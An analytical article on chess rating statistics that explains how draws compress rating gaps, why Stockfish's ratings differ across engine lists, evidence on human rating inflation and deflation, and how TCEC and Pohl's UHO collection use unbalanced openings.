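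The ICCF adopted a version with β₀ = 1.099 and β₁ = 0.170, chosen so that two players rated 1500 draw 60% of their games and two players rated 2500 draw 80%. Under this version, a 2500 player who draws with someone rated 200 points lower scores 0.06 less than expected. That shortfall is three times as large as under the best fit and about a quarter as large as under Elo. The drift drops to 25 points a period. The federation's congress approved the system in August 2022 but voted against adjusting for White's advantage, and the system came into use in 2023.

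In its November 2025 rules, ICCF (2025) keeps the same values while acknowledging that top players draw more than 80% of their games. It uses the lower figure to allow for strong players who draw less often and to give the opponent's rating more influence on the result. The federation thus knowingly uses a less accurate prediction so that ratings still change.

Glickman also corrected how the equations treat draws between equal players. When β₁ is above zero, a draw is a sign of strength, so the unmodified equations raise both ratings whenever two equal players draw. That makes sense in a model where stronger players draw more, but a long series of draws would keep raising everyone's ratings. The ICCF's version counts a draw as exactly half a point, so a draw between equal players leaves their ratings unchanged.

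### The cap on rating gaps

Under the ordinary Elo formula, the draw rate limits how far apart two players can be. Suppose they draw a share q of their games. The stronger player does best by winning all the others, which gives an average score of

(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

The weaker player's score is the remaining q/2. With these two scores, Elo's formula gives a largest possible lead of

400 × log₁₀((2 − q)/q).

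| Share of draws, q | Largest possible rating lead |
|---|---|
| 50% | 191 |
| 75% | 89 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 17 |
| 99% | 3.5 |

Near the top, each percentage point of decisive games allows a lead of up to about 3.5 rating points. Two correspondence players who draw 95% of their games can't be more than about 17 points apart based on their results against each other, even if one of them never loses.

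In practice, engines come very close to the cap. In the April 2025 forum thread *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls*, Modern Times, pohl4711 and supernova quote CCRL's blitz list, where Stockfish 17.1 scored 62.7% over 1,312 games and drew 74% of them. It therefore won about 25.7% and lost about 0.3%, or roughly four games. Its score amounts to a lead of 90 points over its average opponent, and the cap for a 74% draw rate is 92. Stockfish lost so few games that it could have extended its lead much further only by turning more draws into wins.

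Frequent draws limit the rating gap between players only when ratings are based on scores. Suppose one player wins eight games out of 100, loses two and draws 90. Elo's formula converts the resulting 53% score into a lead of 21 points. Glickman's model uses the ratio of wins to losses, four to one, which by itself corresponds to 241 points. The first figure measures how much the stronger player gains from an average game, and the second measures how one-sided the decisive games are, so neither is wrong. But the second figure is uncertain because it rests on only ten decisive games, and a player with no losses would have no finite rating on that measure unless other information limited it.

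### Is there a highest possible rating?

The case for a rating ceiling is that frequent draws cap how far one player can lead another. If an engine drew at least 99% of its games against every possible opponent, under fixed conditions, no opponent could score more than 50.5% against it. Even a perfect player could then lead it by at most 3.5 Elo points in direct play, and no player could lead an engine that never loses. After the 100 draws in TCEC's bonus match, a contributor to *Chess is a Draw* concluded that Stockfish and Leela play perfect chess from the opening position.

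Frequent draws between engines do not show that they could draw against every possible opponent. Their draw rates come from games against a handful of rivals, and engines that learn by similar methods may share blind spots that neither can exploit in the other. KataGo's losses to a program trained specifically against it show how much this can matter in Go. A 100-game match cannot rule out a similar opponent in chess.

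A ceiling in direct play also does not have to apply to a rating list, because lists combine results against many opponents. Two players who always draw with each other can score very differently against weaker ones, as the three tic-tac-toe openings showed, so a list can place them hundreds of points apart.

There is no fixed maximum rating, because only differences between ratings are meaningful, and Ben-Moshe and Genesove note that even the unit of the scale is a convention. A ceiling can be stated only as a distance above a named player, and that distance depends on the playing conditions. Faster games bring more mistakes and so leave more room above any given engine, and unbalanced openings give a stronger player more chances to win.

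Glickman's model sets no upper limit on strength. As strength increases, the probability of a draw between equal players approaches 100% but never reaches it, so perfect play would require an infinite rating. The model also implies that a perfect player would beat any fixed opponent almost every time, under both the fitted and the adopted values. That can't be right if the opponent is sound, because a sound opponent holds the draw against anyone. The model describes the range of strengths in the federation's games well, but it is a poor guide to much higher strengths.

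It seems safe to say that, from the ordinary starting position at slow speeds, the best engines are within a few points of each other, and that a better engine of the same general kind would probably gain only a few points on them in direct play. A run of draws gives almost no information about how much better it would be at everything else, such as winning a good position or saving a bad one.

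## Why rating numbers near the top mislead

Stockfish 17.1, released in March 2025, has a rating of 3854 on one list, 3792 on another and 3524 on a third. The program is the same each time, and none of the three numbers is a mistake. People often call a rating that looks too high "inflated", but they may mean any of four different things:

- Drift: the numbers on a list rise or fall over the years while the skill behind them stays the same. Only a rise of this kind is rating inflation in the strict sense, and a fall is deflation.
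- Compression: frequent draws pull scores towards 50%, so rating gaps shrink even though the players are as far apart as ever.
- Anchoring: two lists use different reference ratings or different groups of players, so their numbers do not share a scale.
- Self-comparison: a developer measures a new version only against its own earlier versions, and the gain is smaller against other opponents.

Several of these effects can distort one rating, and not all in the same direction. Compression makes the best engines look closer together than they are, while self-comparison makes a new version look further ahead than it is. To tell the effects apart, a tester has to change one condition and keep the others fixed.

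| Suspected cause | Test | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Compare the quality of play at the same rating on two dates | The same number now goes with better or worse play |
| Compression | Let the same players meet under conditions that produce fewer draws | The gap widens but the order stays the same |
| Anchoring | Compare the gap between two players who appear on both lists | The ratings differ but the gap does not |
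| Self-comparison | Play the old and new versions against unrelated programs, with the same openings and clock | The new version's lead shrinks |

Published lists seldom allow such a clean comparison. When Modern Times and colleagues compared two lists to judge the effect of the openings, Andrew Grant, another contributor to the thread, objected that the lists also differed in many other ways.

### One program on several lists

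| List | Stockfish 17.1 | Openings | Clock for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pohl, January 2026 | 3854 | Unbalanced | 3 minutes + 1 second a move |
| CCRL blitz, April 2025 | 3816 ± 17 | General book | 2 minutes + 1 second a move |
| CCRL blitz, May 2026 | 3792 ± 10 | General book | 2 minutes + 1 second a move |
| Computer Chess Index, March 2026 | 3646 | Balanced | 2 minutes 24 seconds + 1.12 seconds a move |
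| Computer Chess Index, March 2026 | 3627 | Balanced | 1 minute + 0.6 seconds a move |
| Computer Chess Index, March 2026 | 3524 | Balanced | 8 seconds + 0.08 seconds a move |

The number at the top of a rating list is a convention. *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (Pohl, 2026) fixes Stockfish 17.1 at 3854 and rates the other engines relative to it. Pohl calls the points "Celo", for computer Elo, because no realistic human scale exists for programs this strong. The Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent rating list, puts the same program up to 330 points lower, but the two lists don't conflict because only differences within a list have meaning.

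An engine's rating depends on its opponents as well as on the anchor. Pohl (2025) gives Stockfish 16 a rating of 3821 on a list of 16 strong engines and 3779 on a much longer list, with stated margins of error of four points or less. Both lists used the same kind of openings and the same time control. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports 4093 for Stockfish 18 in Fischer Random chess and 3829 in Chess324, two variants that shuffle the starting pieces. The engine Reckless is eight points ahead of Stockfish in Fischer Random and seven behind in Chess324.

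In the 2024 forum thread *Chess is a Draw*, one contributor took a leading engine's rating as a sign that the highest possible rating in chess is about 3700. Uri Blass replied that the top engine on CCRL's blitz list was then rated above 3800, while the top engine on its slower list was rated below 3650. Taken literally, these ratings would mean that Stockfish plays worse with more time. Blass added that erratic engines, which sometimes beat strong opponents and sometimes lose to weak ones, narrow the rating gaps on any list that includes them.

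A program's rating can also change when the program does not. Stockfish 17.1 lost 24 points on CCRL's blitz list between April 2025 and May 2026, as its number of games rose from 1,312 to 3,086. It was still doing about as well against its opponents, with its lead over the average opponent going from 79.5 points to 76.3. The other 21 points of the fall came from a lower average rating for the opponents, some of which may have been different engines.

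### How draws shrink the gaps

If the lists differed only in their anchors, the gap between two engines would be the same on each. The next table shows Stockfish 17.1's lead over three engines that appear in the same version on CCRL's May 2026 list and on Pohl's.

| Opponent | Lead on CCRL blitz | Lead on Pohl's list |
|---|---|---|
| Berserk, June 2025 version | 26 | 117 |
| Komodo Dragon 3.3 | 29 | 166 |
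| Stormphrax 7.0 | 43 | 187 |

Both lists have the same order, but the leads on Pohl's are more than four times as large. Stockfish drew 74.8% of its games on the CCRL list and 49.0% on Pohl's, where the openings give one side an advantage. Frequent draws limit how large rating gaps can be, so the much narrower spread on CCRL's list is consistent with compression.

Differences in computing power and rating software also contribute. CCRL gave these engines eight processor cores each, while Pohl gave them one thread. According to Modern Times, a contributor to the thread on test openings, CCRL's rating program, BayesElo, gives the top engines ratings that are much closer together than Pohl's program, Ordo, does.

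The Computer Chess Index allows a cleaner comparison because it tests the same versions at three speeds with one opening book and one type of processor. Stockfish 17.1 leads Stockfish 10, released in 2018, by 395 points at the fastest speed, 305 at the middle one and 253 at the slowest. With more time, both versions make fewer losing mistakes, so the newer one has fewer chances to win. The older version may also gain more from the extra time because it has more room to improve.

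Stockfish's FAQ illustrates the problem with a 100-game match that ends in 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5%, a lead of only 60 Elo points. Yet if the engines were equally strong, the chance of a particular one winning at least 19 of the 21 decisive games would be about 1 in 9,000.

### Gains over a program's own earlier versions

With each major release, the Stockfish project announces an Elo gain over an earlier version. The next table compares those gains with the rating differences on the two independent lists. For the Computer Chess Index, it gives the range over the three speeds.

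| Release | Official gain | Pohl's list, unbalanced openings | Computer Chess Index, balanced openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 over 10 (2020) | 50 | – | 29 to 61 |
| 17 over 16 (2024) | up to 46 | – | 7 to 17 |
| 17.1 over 17 (2025) | up to 20 | about 11 | 2 to 10 |
| 18 over 17 (2026) | up to 46 | about 33 | 10 to 31 |
| 19 over 18 (2026) | up to 44 | – | not yet listed |

The Stockfish team announced version 11 as 50 points stronger than its predecessor, and the Index agreed. For Stockfish 17, Stockfish 17.1 and Stockfish 18, the official gain is larger than any of the Index's three figures. Pohl's figure of 11 for version 17.1 compares two editions of the list, so it assumes that the scale did not shift between them. The 33 for version 18 adds those 11 points to the 22 by which a build from January 2026, three weeks before the release, led version 17.1. (Counted by game pairs, the 22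 becomes 68, which is a reminder that even the unit depends on the method of scoring.)

Random error in the official tests cannot explain the difference. In late 2025, a contributor to the thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Uski, 2025) quoted two official tests in which the development version led version 17 by 44.76 and 40.45 points, each with a margin of error of 1.3. Uski's own test of 4,902 games gave a lead of 42 points, with a margin of error of 4. An outsider with a home computer can therefore reproduce the official result by playing the same kind of match.

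Small tests can mislead. Uski's *Stockfish 17* reports a 400-game match between versions 17 and 16.1 from unbalanced openings, in which the newer version won 96 games, the older won 95, and 209 were drawn. Uski took this to show minimal progress in six months. But the margin of error for a match of that size is about 24 rating points if the games are independent, and somewhat less if each opening is played twice with the sides swapped, so the result is consistent with no progress and also with a gain of 15 points. Stockfish's developers recommend tens of thousands of games to measure differences at this level.

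The Computer Chess Index may be noisy too, as its Stockfish page lists no margins of error or numbers of games. Version 18 leads version 17.1 by 29 points at the fastest speed, ties it at the middle one and leads by 19 at the slowest. Version 15 rates below version 14.1 at the slowest speed. Real improvements rarely come and go like this, so the ratings probably have errors of around ten points. But noise should favour the new version about as often as the old one, and the Index shows a smaller gain than the official one for all three recent releases, so something else must account for part of the difference.

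The choice of test openings is one reason ratings near the top mislead. In the thread on test openings, Stefan Pohl says that Stockfish's developers built their own, much larger file of unbalanced openings, mostly from games on Lichess. The project's notes on Stockfish 16.1 confirm that its testing book comes from the Lichess database and is ten times larger than the previous one. The Index starts from a balanced book, so draws make the measured gain smaller.

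The choice of opponent can also make the developers' measured gain larger than the gain in Pohl's rating. The developers keep a change if it helps the program beat the version without it. A change that exploits a weakness in the previous version would pass this test, but it might help less against engines with other weaknesses. Pohl's rating for a new version is based mostly on games against other engines, so it would reflect only part of that gain.

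The test hardware can also contribute to a rating gain. Pohl attributes some of the gain before version 18 to a change that makes the engine faster when many single-threaded copies run on one machine at once, as testers do to save time. Somebody who analyses a game with one copy on a laptop would get no benefit from the change. Uski pointed out that another testing site had found no gain from it, and Pohl answered that the site ran each copy on eight threads.

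Finally, the announcements say "up to", so they presumably quote the best of several tests, and they do not state that test's time control or openings.

For version 18, the three Index figures average about 23 points, Pohl's list gives 33 and direct matches against version 17 give 40 to 45. A rough guess is that the openings explain about ten points of the difference and playing only against the predecessor about another ten, but the three sources also differ in clock, hardware and rating software. The figures do suggest that no single cause explains the whole difference.

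According to its announcement, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 rating points and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost against version 18. CCRL was only starting to test it in early September 2026. If the recent pattern holds, independent lists with balanced openings will show a gain of 10 to 30 points.

The gains are large enough to show that each version is better than the last, but adding them up is misleading. The announced gains for versions 17, 18 and 19 add up to as much as 136 points over version 16. The first two gains total 92 points in the announcements but between 20 and 44 on the Index.

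### AlphaGo Zero's 5185

The best-known ratings of this kind come from Go. In 2017, DeepMind published a rating of 5185 for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game only by playing against itself. On the same scale, its predecessor AlphaGo Master was rated 4858, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3739, and the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3144. Ties cannot have compressed these ratings, because the scoring included a half point for White that made ties impossible.

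AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, which by itself amounts to a lead of 363 points. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5185 is harder to interpret as a distance from human players. DeepMind's researchers included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to humans. They explained that the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high, because games between related programs bias them upwards. Those two matches provided only ten games against humans. AlphaGo Master had also won all 60 of its online games against professionals, but a perfect score doesn't correspond to a finite rating difference.

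Taken literally, the ratings predict that the 2015 version of AlphaGo would win about one game in 127,000 against AlphaGo Zero, a rate too low for any match to check. It is also doubtful that AlphaGo Zero's lead would carry over to different kinds of opponents, since KataGo has lost to a specialist program that amateurs can beat. AlphaGo Zero was certainly far stronger than its predecessors, but its rating of 5185 is weak evidence of how it would do against opponents outside the AlphaGo family.

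### Drift in engine lists

An unchanged program is a good check on rating drift because its skill stays the same. After CCRL's August 2025 update, Yves De Billoëz reported that one version of their engine was losing about five points every few months, and suspected that new engines at the top were taking points from those below.

De Billoëz used a comparison tool on CCRL's website to see how ratings had changed since January. Engines below 1600 had mostly lost points, engines around 2700 had mostly gained, and those rated higher had lost a little. A single cause pulling the whole list down would not produce that pattern. Because CCRL recalculates all its ratings from all its games, each new engine changes the estimates for its opponents, then for their opponents, and so on. These changes are small compared with the gaps between rating lists, but a difference of five points between ratings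 from different years has no clear meaning.

### Have human ratings inflated?

The masters of 1978 can't play those of 2008, so Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, compared the quality of their moves. They judged the moves with Rybka 3, the strongest engine on CCRL's list at the time. If ratings had inflated, a player rated 2500 in 2008 would choose worse moves than a player rated 2500 in 1978.

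They used games from 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09, played in individual tournaments at standard speeds, in which both players were rated within about ten points of a round number such as 2500 or 2600. They skipped the first eight moves of each game to avoid counting memorised openings, and left out repeated positions and those in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. Each set contained at least 5,000 positions. They found that players with the same rating chose moves of about the same quality in all three periods, and concluded that there had been "little or no" rating inflation.

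The study had enough games from 1976–79 only for players rated 2300 to 2600, so it does not cover the world's best players over the whole period. Regan and Haworth put Rybka's strength, at the search depth they used, between 2650 and 2700, so it would have been less reliable for judging players at 2700. Its errors should affect all three periods similarly, though. Players in 2008 also prepared with engines, often beyond the eighth move, which would raise their agreement with Rybka and could hide some inflation. Even so, a large rise in ratings without a rise in skill would probably have shown up in the results.

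More recent evidence points to deflation. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, examined five years of games at standard speeds for FIDE. Players rated 200 points above their opponents should have scored 76% but scored 68%, which matches a gap of about 131 points. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against players rated 1400, rather than the 8% the formula predicts. Players rated 1000 points apart were less than 600 points apart in strength, judged by their results against the same opponents.

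Sonas describes the ratings as too spread out but does not claim that any group as a whole is overrated. Players rated 1500 to 1700 did worse than expected against weaker opponents and better than expected against stronger ones. Among the best engines, ratings are instead too close together, because draws reduce real differences in skill to small rating gaps.

Favourites would fall somewhat short of their expected scores even on a sound list, because ratings are estimates, and players who have recently been lucky are rated too high and then fall back. But the shortfall grew steadily over 15 years, which luck alone would not cause. Sonas mainly blames the formula for a new player's first rating. From 2010 to 2013, players who started between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, so their first ratings were too low. These points came from established players,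 who then became slightly underrated and took points from their other opponents. Each January from 2010 to 2024, the list had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or more, although the number of weaker players grew enormously.

In a supplementary report for FIDE, Sonas judged that deflation had almost certainly reached the top 1,000 players, and the final report places it in the 2600s. The evidence at the top is thinner, because the number of masters would also hold steady if few newcomers became masters. But it goes against the common belief that today's high ratings are inflated. Draws jumped after 2020, which Ben-Moshe and Genesove link to better engines. This also suggests deflation, because players seem to have improved without a rise in their ratings.

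FIDE's rating changes took effect on 1 March 2024 (*New rating regulations come into force*, 2024). FIDE made a one-time increase to every rating between 1000 and 2000, equal to 40% of the distance to 2000, so 1000 became 1400 and 1500 became 1700. It also raised the minimum rating to 1400 and changed how it calculates first ratings. The increase, which Sonas calls a "compression", corrects a spread that was too wide and is unrelated to draws. It did not change ratings above 2000, so any deflation among masters remained.

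An early check found that ratings were still falling. In October 2024, *FIDE rating changes* (vladchess, 2024) divided players into those likely to improve and a stable group. The stable group had lost three points on average in seven months, though that is too short a time to judge the reform.

The 2024 rules also opened a way to gain points without improving. FIDE treats a rating difference of more than 400 points as exactly 400, so a top player who beats a much weaker opponent gains 0.8 points, however large the real difference. Until March 2024, a player could use this rule only once in each event. Twenty such wins earn 16 points, more than the 12 that separated Carlsen from the next two players in December 2026. In the autumn of 2025, FIDE stopped applying the rule to players rated 2650 or more, as *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports.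 Emil Sutovsky, FIDE's chief executive, said that Hikaru Nakamura's games had prompted the change, but that at least five other players of that level had regularly played much weaker opponents. The grandmaster David Howell called the reform short-sighted and said that such "farming" had never been a big issue.

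## Starting from unequal positions

Pohl's rating list shows much wider gaps between the strongest engines than CCRL's, partly because its games start from positions that favour one side. Checkers players adopted a similar method long before chess programmers did. Organisers draw the first three moves by lot from a list of accepted openings, so neither player can choose the safe openings they know best. The two players usually play the resulting position twice, switching sides after the first game.

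The list of starting positions has to exclude some openings. Of the 19 three-move openings in the checkers proof, one is lost for Black, so two perfect players who played it once from each side would each win one game. In computer chess, testers deliberately choose positions where one side is close to winning, and the method depends on how well they judge that.

### How one opening can separate two engines

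The method has four steps:

1. Choose a position in which one side, usually White, has an advantage that may or may not be enough to win.
2. Let engine A play the better side against engine B.
3. Exchange sides and play the same position again.
4. Add up the two results.

The better side very rarely loses, so nearly every game ends in a win for that side or a draw. If A wins with the better side and B draws with it, A wins the game pair 1.5–0.5. The pair ends 1–1 if both engines win with the better side, which is called a double win, or if both games are drawn. The unfair opening affects both engines equally. A pair can't show whether A attacked better than B or defended better, because A did both against the same opponent.

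In games 83 and 84 of the 2023 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) final, for example, Leela and Stockfish each played White from the same line of the King's Indian Defence. Leela pushed a pawn through and won. Stockfish could not find a way past the locked pawns, and its game as White ended in a draw on move 379, a TCEC record, after about 350 moves without progress, so Leela won the pair. The blog My TCEC Experience describes both games in *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023) and the posts around it.

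A position's game-theoretic value is a win, a draw or a loss, so strictly speaking no position is "close to winning". Perfect players would tie every pair of games, drawing both from a drawn position and winning one each from a won position. Testers look for a practical border, made up of drawn positions that are hard to hold and won positions that are hard to win. Which positions these are depends on who is playing.

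Testers want openings that the better side wins about half the time, because these produce the fewest tied pairs. If two well-matched engines each have probability p of winning with the better side and otherwise draw, one of them wins the pair with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 50%, but only 18% when p is 10% or 90%, so openings that are too mild or too harsh waste games.

### How TCEC chooses its openings

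TCEC engines play through a series of leagues, and the top two meet in a 100-game final, playing 50 openings once from each side. According to Lichess' *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal*, each engine had two hours per game plus ten seconds a move. The average game in the 2023 final lasted more than four hours, so the 100 games took over 400 hours. Stockfish's developers can play tens of thousands of quick games to measure a small difference in strength, but TCEC cannot, so it needs openings that make each game more informative.

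In an undated set of answers about openings, TCEC explains why its games do not begin from the ordinary starting position. In a 100-game test between leading engines, 88% of the games fell into five of the standard opening categories. With strong, well-matched engines and long games, the organisers expected a draw rate close to 90%. They worried mainly that luck would decide the result. If 95 of 100 games are draws, the champion may have won three games to two, which hardly shows that it is the better engine. Season 14 came close to this, when Stockfish beat Leela by ten wins to nine with 81 draws.

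TCEC uses more biased openings in its higher leagues. It adds no bias in the lower leagues, where engines make enough mistakes to produce wins anyway. In League 1, the evaluation at the book exit, where the forced moves end, usually favours one side by 0.40 to 0.65 pawns. The range is 0.50 to 0.80 in the Premier Division, and the evaluation sometimes exceeds 1.00 in the final.

Noomen has chosen the openings for the final since season 9. For season 20, Noomen averaged Stockfish's evaluation of each position after five minutes with Leela's after two. Noomen left out lines likely to lead to many exchanges, lines with symmetrical pawns, and lines that seemed too easy for the better side to win, and preferred lines with a draw rate of 50% or less in correspondence chess.

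Noomen used the results to set a lower limit for Leela's evaluation at book exit. In season 20, one engine won 14 of the 50 pairs, and in all but two of those Leela's evaluation was +0.40 or more. Noomen attributed the two exceptions to blunders by Leela in drawish positions. A few months later, using seasons 19 and 20 together, Noomen gave a more cautious limit, saying that an opening Leela evaluates below +0.30 is almost certain to end in a draw. The books for seasons 21 and 22 therefore mostly used openings that Leela evaluated between about +0.30 and +0.50.

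There is no equally clear upper limit. Noomen warned that riskier lines make a double win more likely, but he preferred a double win to two uneventful draws because the score is the same and the games are more exciting. That preference makes sense for a broadcaster, but the two results are equally uninformative for measurement. In Chessdom's *TCEC S22 Superfinal starts today*, Noomen and the grandmaster Matthew Sadler explained that the aim by season 22 was a pair that ends 1.5–0.5.

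These evaluations apply only to one engine and often only to one version of it. A pair in season 20 began at +0.36 by Leela's evaluation and +1.05 by Stockfish's. In 2022, Stockfish's developers rescaled its evaluations so that +1.00 means roughly an even chance of winning against itself at their slower testing speed. Its figures from before and after that change can't be compared directly.

For season 28, a helper's script ran hundreds of candidate lines through Stockfish and Leela for seven to ten minutes each on a machine with 512 threads, Noomen wrote in Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025). Most of the 50 lines chosen ended with evaluations between 0.90 and 1.10, which Noomen called the edge between a win and a draw. Two lines favoured Black. Noomen also looked for positions where the engines expected different continuations, because when they expect the same moves, both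 games of a pair may play out identically for a long time. In one 2023 pair, the games shared their first 53 half-moves.

An older approach relied more directly on disagreement between engines. *The Superfinal* (Hair, 2014) describes choosing positions for the later stages of a 2014 season. The leading engines evaluated these positions very differently, but the positions did not heavily favour either side. At least one engine must be wrong about such a position, so it might expose a real misunderstanding. Noomen's book for season 28 also included a few lines of this kind. Choosing positions that both engines judge to be near the border is weaker in this respect, because the likely finalists help set their own test and the selection will not reveal an error they share.

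### Results of the finals

The next table gives the finals for season 13 and those since season 18, as listed by Chessdom, the chess news site that organises TCEC. Stockfish won all of them.

| Season | Year | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Opponent wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2018 | Komodo | 16 | 78 | 6 | 55–45 |
| 18 | 2020 | Leela | 23 | 61 | 16 | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 | 2020 | Leela | 18 | 73 | 9 | 54.5–45.5 |
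| 20 | 2021 | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53–47 |
| 21 | 2021 | Leela | 19 | 74 | 7 | 56–44 |
| 22 | 2022 | Komodo Dragon | 28 | 63 | 9 | 59.5–40.5 |
| 23 | 2022 | Leela | 27 | 63 | 10 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 24 | 2023 | Leela | 20 | 64 | 16 | 52–48 |
| 25 | 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52–48 |
| 26 | 2024 | Leela | 31 | 52 | 17 | 57–43 |
| 27 | 2025 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 | 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5–42.5 |
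| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59–41 |

No result for a season 30 final had appeared by early December 2026, although TCEC had held two of its shorter events that autumn.

Draws fell from 78 in season 13 to 36 in season 29 while the engines became much stronger. Stronger play should have produced more draws, so the openings must have caused the fall. The fall was not steady, partly because Noomen thought the season 18 book had gone too far and chose a milder one for season 20. TCEC once aimed for a draw rate of 65% to 80% in the final, and every final since season 22 has been below that range.

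The winner's lead did not grow in proportion to the number of wins. Stockfish led by ten wins in season 13, when 22 games had a winner, and by 18 in season 29, when 64 games had a winner. The largest lead in any final is still Stockfish's 20-win lead over Komodo in season 12, when 62 games were drawn. The totals alone can't explain this because the engines and opponents changed from year to year, but the game pairs partly explain it.

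For five seasons, published counts of pairs and wins are enough to work out how the 50 pairs ended, assuming that no engine won both games of a pair except once in season 28.

| Season | Drawn games | Pairs won by one engine | Double wins | Pairs with two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78 | 14 | 4 | 32 |
| 21 | 74 | 22 | 2 | 26 |
| 22 | 63 | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| 25 | 50 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| 28 | 43 | 24 | 16 | 10 |

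Season 21 had 31 more draws than season 28 but almost as many pairs won by one engine. Most of the extra wins in season 28 came in double wins, which cancel out. In season 22, Stockfish did not lose any opening, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points*, so Komodo Dragon's nine wins all came from positions that Stockfish also won. In season 27, four of five consecutive pairs were double wins, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 71-80* (2024). Season 29 had enough wins that both games must have had a winner in at least 14 of the 50 pairs.

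The draw rate is a poor guide to how well a set of openings separates stronger players from weaker ones, because a set of completely lost positions would produce no draws and still not separate them.

In the season 28 final, Stockfish won both games of a pair against Leela, which no engine had done in a final for a long time. The result owed little to chess skill. My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Leela lost one of the games by running out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug in how it managed its clock.

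### Season 20: the same engines with rising bias

Finals from different years differ in engines, hardware and openings, so comparing them is a weak test of how opening bias affects results. Season 20 is a better test because the same two engines played all 50 openings, which Noomen ordered by book exit from most balanced to most lopsided. Engines do not tire, and TCEC lets developers update them during a stage only to fix a serious bug. If the pattern of results changed during the match, the openings are the most likely cause.

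Sadler reports in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish and Leela each won five of the first 70 games. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30, and Leela won three.

| Games | Stockfish wins | Draws | Leela wins | Share with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–70 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 14% |
| 71–100 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 40% |

The growth in the share of games with a winner is far too large to be luck. More bias clearly produces more wins.

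It is less certain that the bias revealed a stronger engine. If Stockfish's true share of the wins had been the same throughout the match, a split at least as uneven as 5–5 followed by 9–3 would still occur about one time in five. The interpretation is more convincing because season 19 had gone the same way. The scores were level as late as game 51, and Stockfish pulled ahead as the openings became more unbalanced. Sadler attributes both results to Stockfish being better at winning good positions and holding bad ones. Neither engine had to do much of either in the more balanced openings.

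The ordering was also imperfect. Games 5 and 6 should have been among the most balanced of the match, but White won both. The opening came from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. Sadler had once evaluated the position with AlphaZero, which gave White an expected score of 77.3%. Stockfish needed a very deep search before its evaluation showed a clear advantage, which may explain why the line came so early in the book. A few minutes of analysis can lead to a wrong judgment about whether a position is won or drawn, and the error becomes clear only when the engines play it out.

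Season 20 also shows that the right amount of bias depends on the opponents. TCEC used a new, highly biased book for its Premier Division, the league that decides which engines reach the final. Leela won 24 of its 28 games with White and Stockfish won 22. Both finished on 38 points out of 56, and they drew their eight-game mini-match. Sadler thought the bias was too strong, since the leaders should have to work harder to reach the final. An opening that is a hard test for two equal engines may be an easy win against a weaker one, and a league usually gives every engine the same openings.

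### Season 25: many wins and a narrow result

Fewer draws do not always make a result clearer. Draws fell from 64 in season 24 to 50 in season 25, but Stockfish led by four wins in both seasons, a score of 52–48.

Stockfish won nine of the first 32 pairs and Leela won one. Leela then won four of the remaining 18 and Stockfish none, and the blogger remarked that Leela seemed to have somehow become stronger. The final count was nine pairs to five, and two equal engines would produce a gap at least that wide in about four matches out of ten. In season 28, by contrast, Stockfish won 19 pairs and Leela five, and equal engines would produce a gap at least that wide in fewer than one match in a hundred.

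Leela won the last four of the 14 pairs that had a winner, and this late change is hard to explain. If the 14 results were shuffled at random, Leela would win the last four only about once in 200 shuffles. The run could still be chance, because anyone looking back over a long match can find some unlikely pattern in it. The later openings may also have happened to suit Leela. If so, a different 50 openings could have produced a different margin, and the result of a final this long depends on the choice of openings as well as the strength of the engines.

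Eighteen of the 50 pairs were double wins, which suggests that many of the lines were beyond the border between a draw and a win for these two engines. A double win does not prove that the starting position was lost, because a better defender might have held the position that both engines lost. In games 87 and 88, for instance, Stockfish won with White in a little over 80 moves, but Leela needed 121 moves to win from the same opening, which was not a simple win. Testers would have to play a position many more times to tell whether it was hopeless or only difficult, and TCEC uses each final's book only once.

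### Pohl's openings from human games

Rating lists need thousands of starting positions, far more than one person can pick by hand, so Stefan Pohl built a large public collection called Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO). He had earlier built artificial sets, including one with positions altered so that Black could not castle kingside, but many chess enthusiasts did not accept them as real chess. UHO contains only moves that people have played.

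For *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl took a commercial database of games, kept those in which both players were rated at least 2200, and cut each one off after six or eight moves. Pohl then removed duplicate positions and any position in which a queen had already left the board, leaving 185,983 lines of six moves and 532,810 lines of eight. Komodo Dragon evaluated each final position for ten seconds, which took about 80 days.

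Pohl sorted the positions in which White is clearly better into eight overlapping bands, from +0.85 to +0.94 at the bottom to +1.20 to +1.29 at the top. Each step up lowers the draw rate by about five percentage points, so a tester can pick the band that suits the engines. Pohl recommends a draw rate of 45% to 60%. Above that, too many games are uninformative draws. Below it, double wins become so common that rating gaps start to shrink again. As engines and computers improve, testers can move up a band. (Even the same engine's numbers need care here: Komodo Dragon 3.3 gives evaluations about a quarter of a pawn lower than version 2.6, which Pohl had used for the previous edition.)

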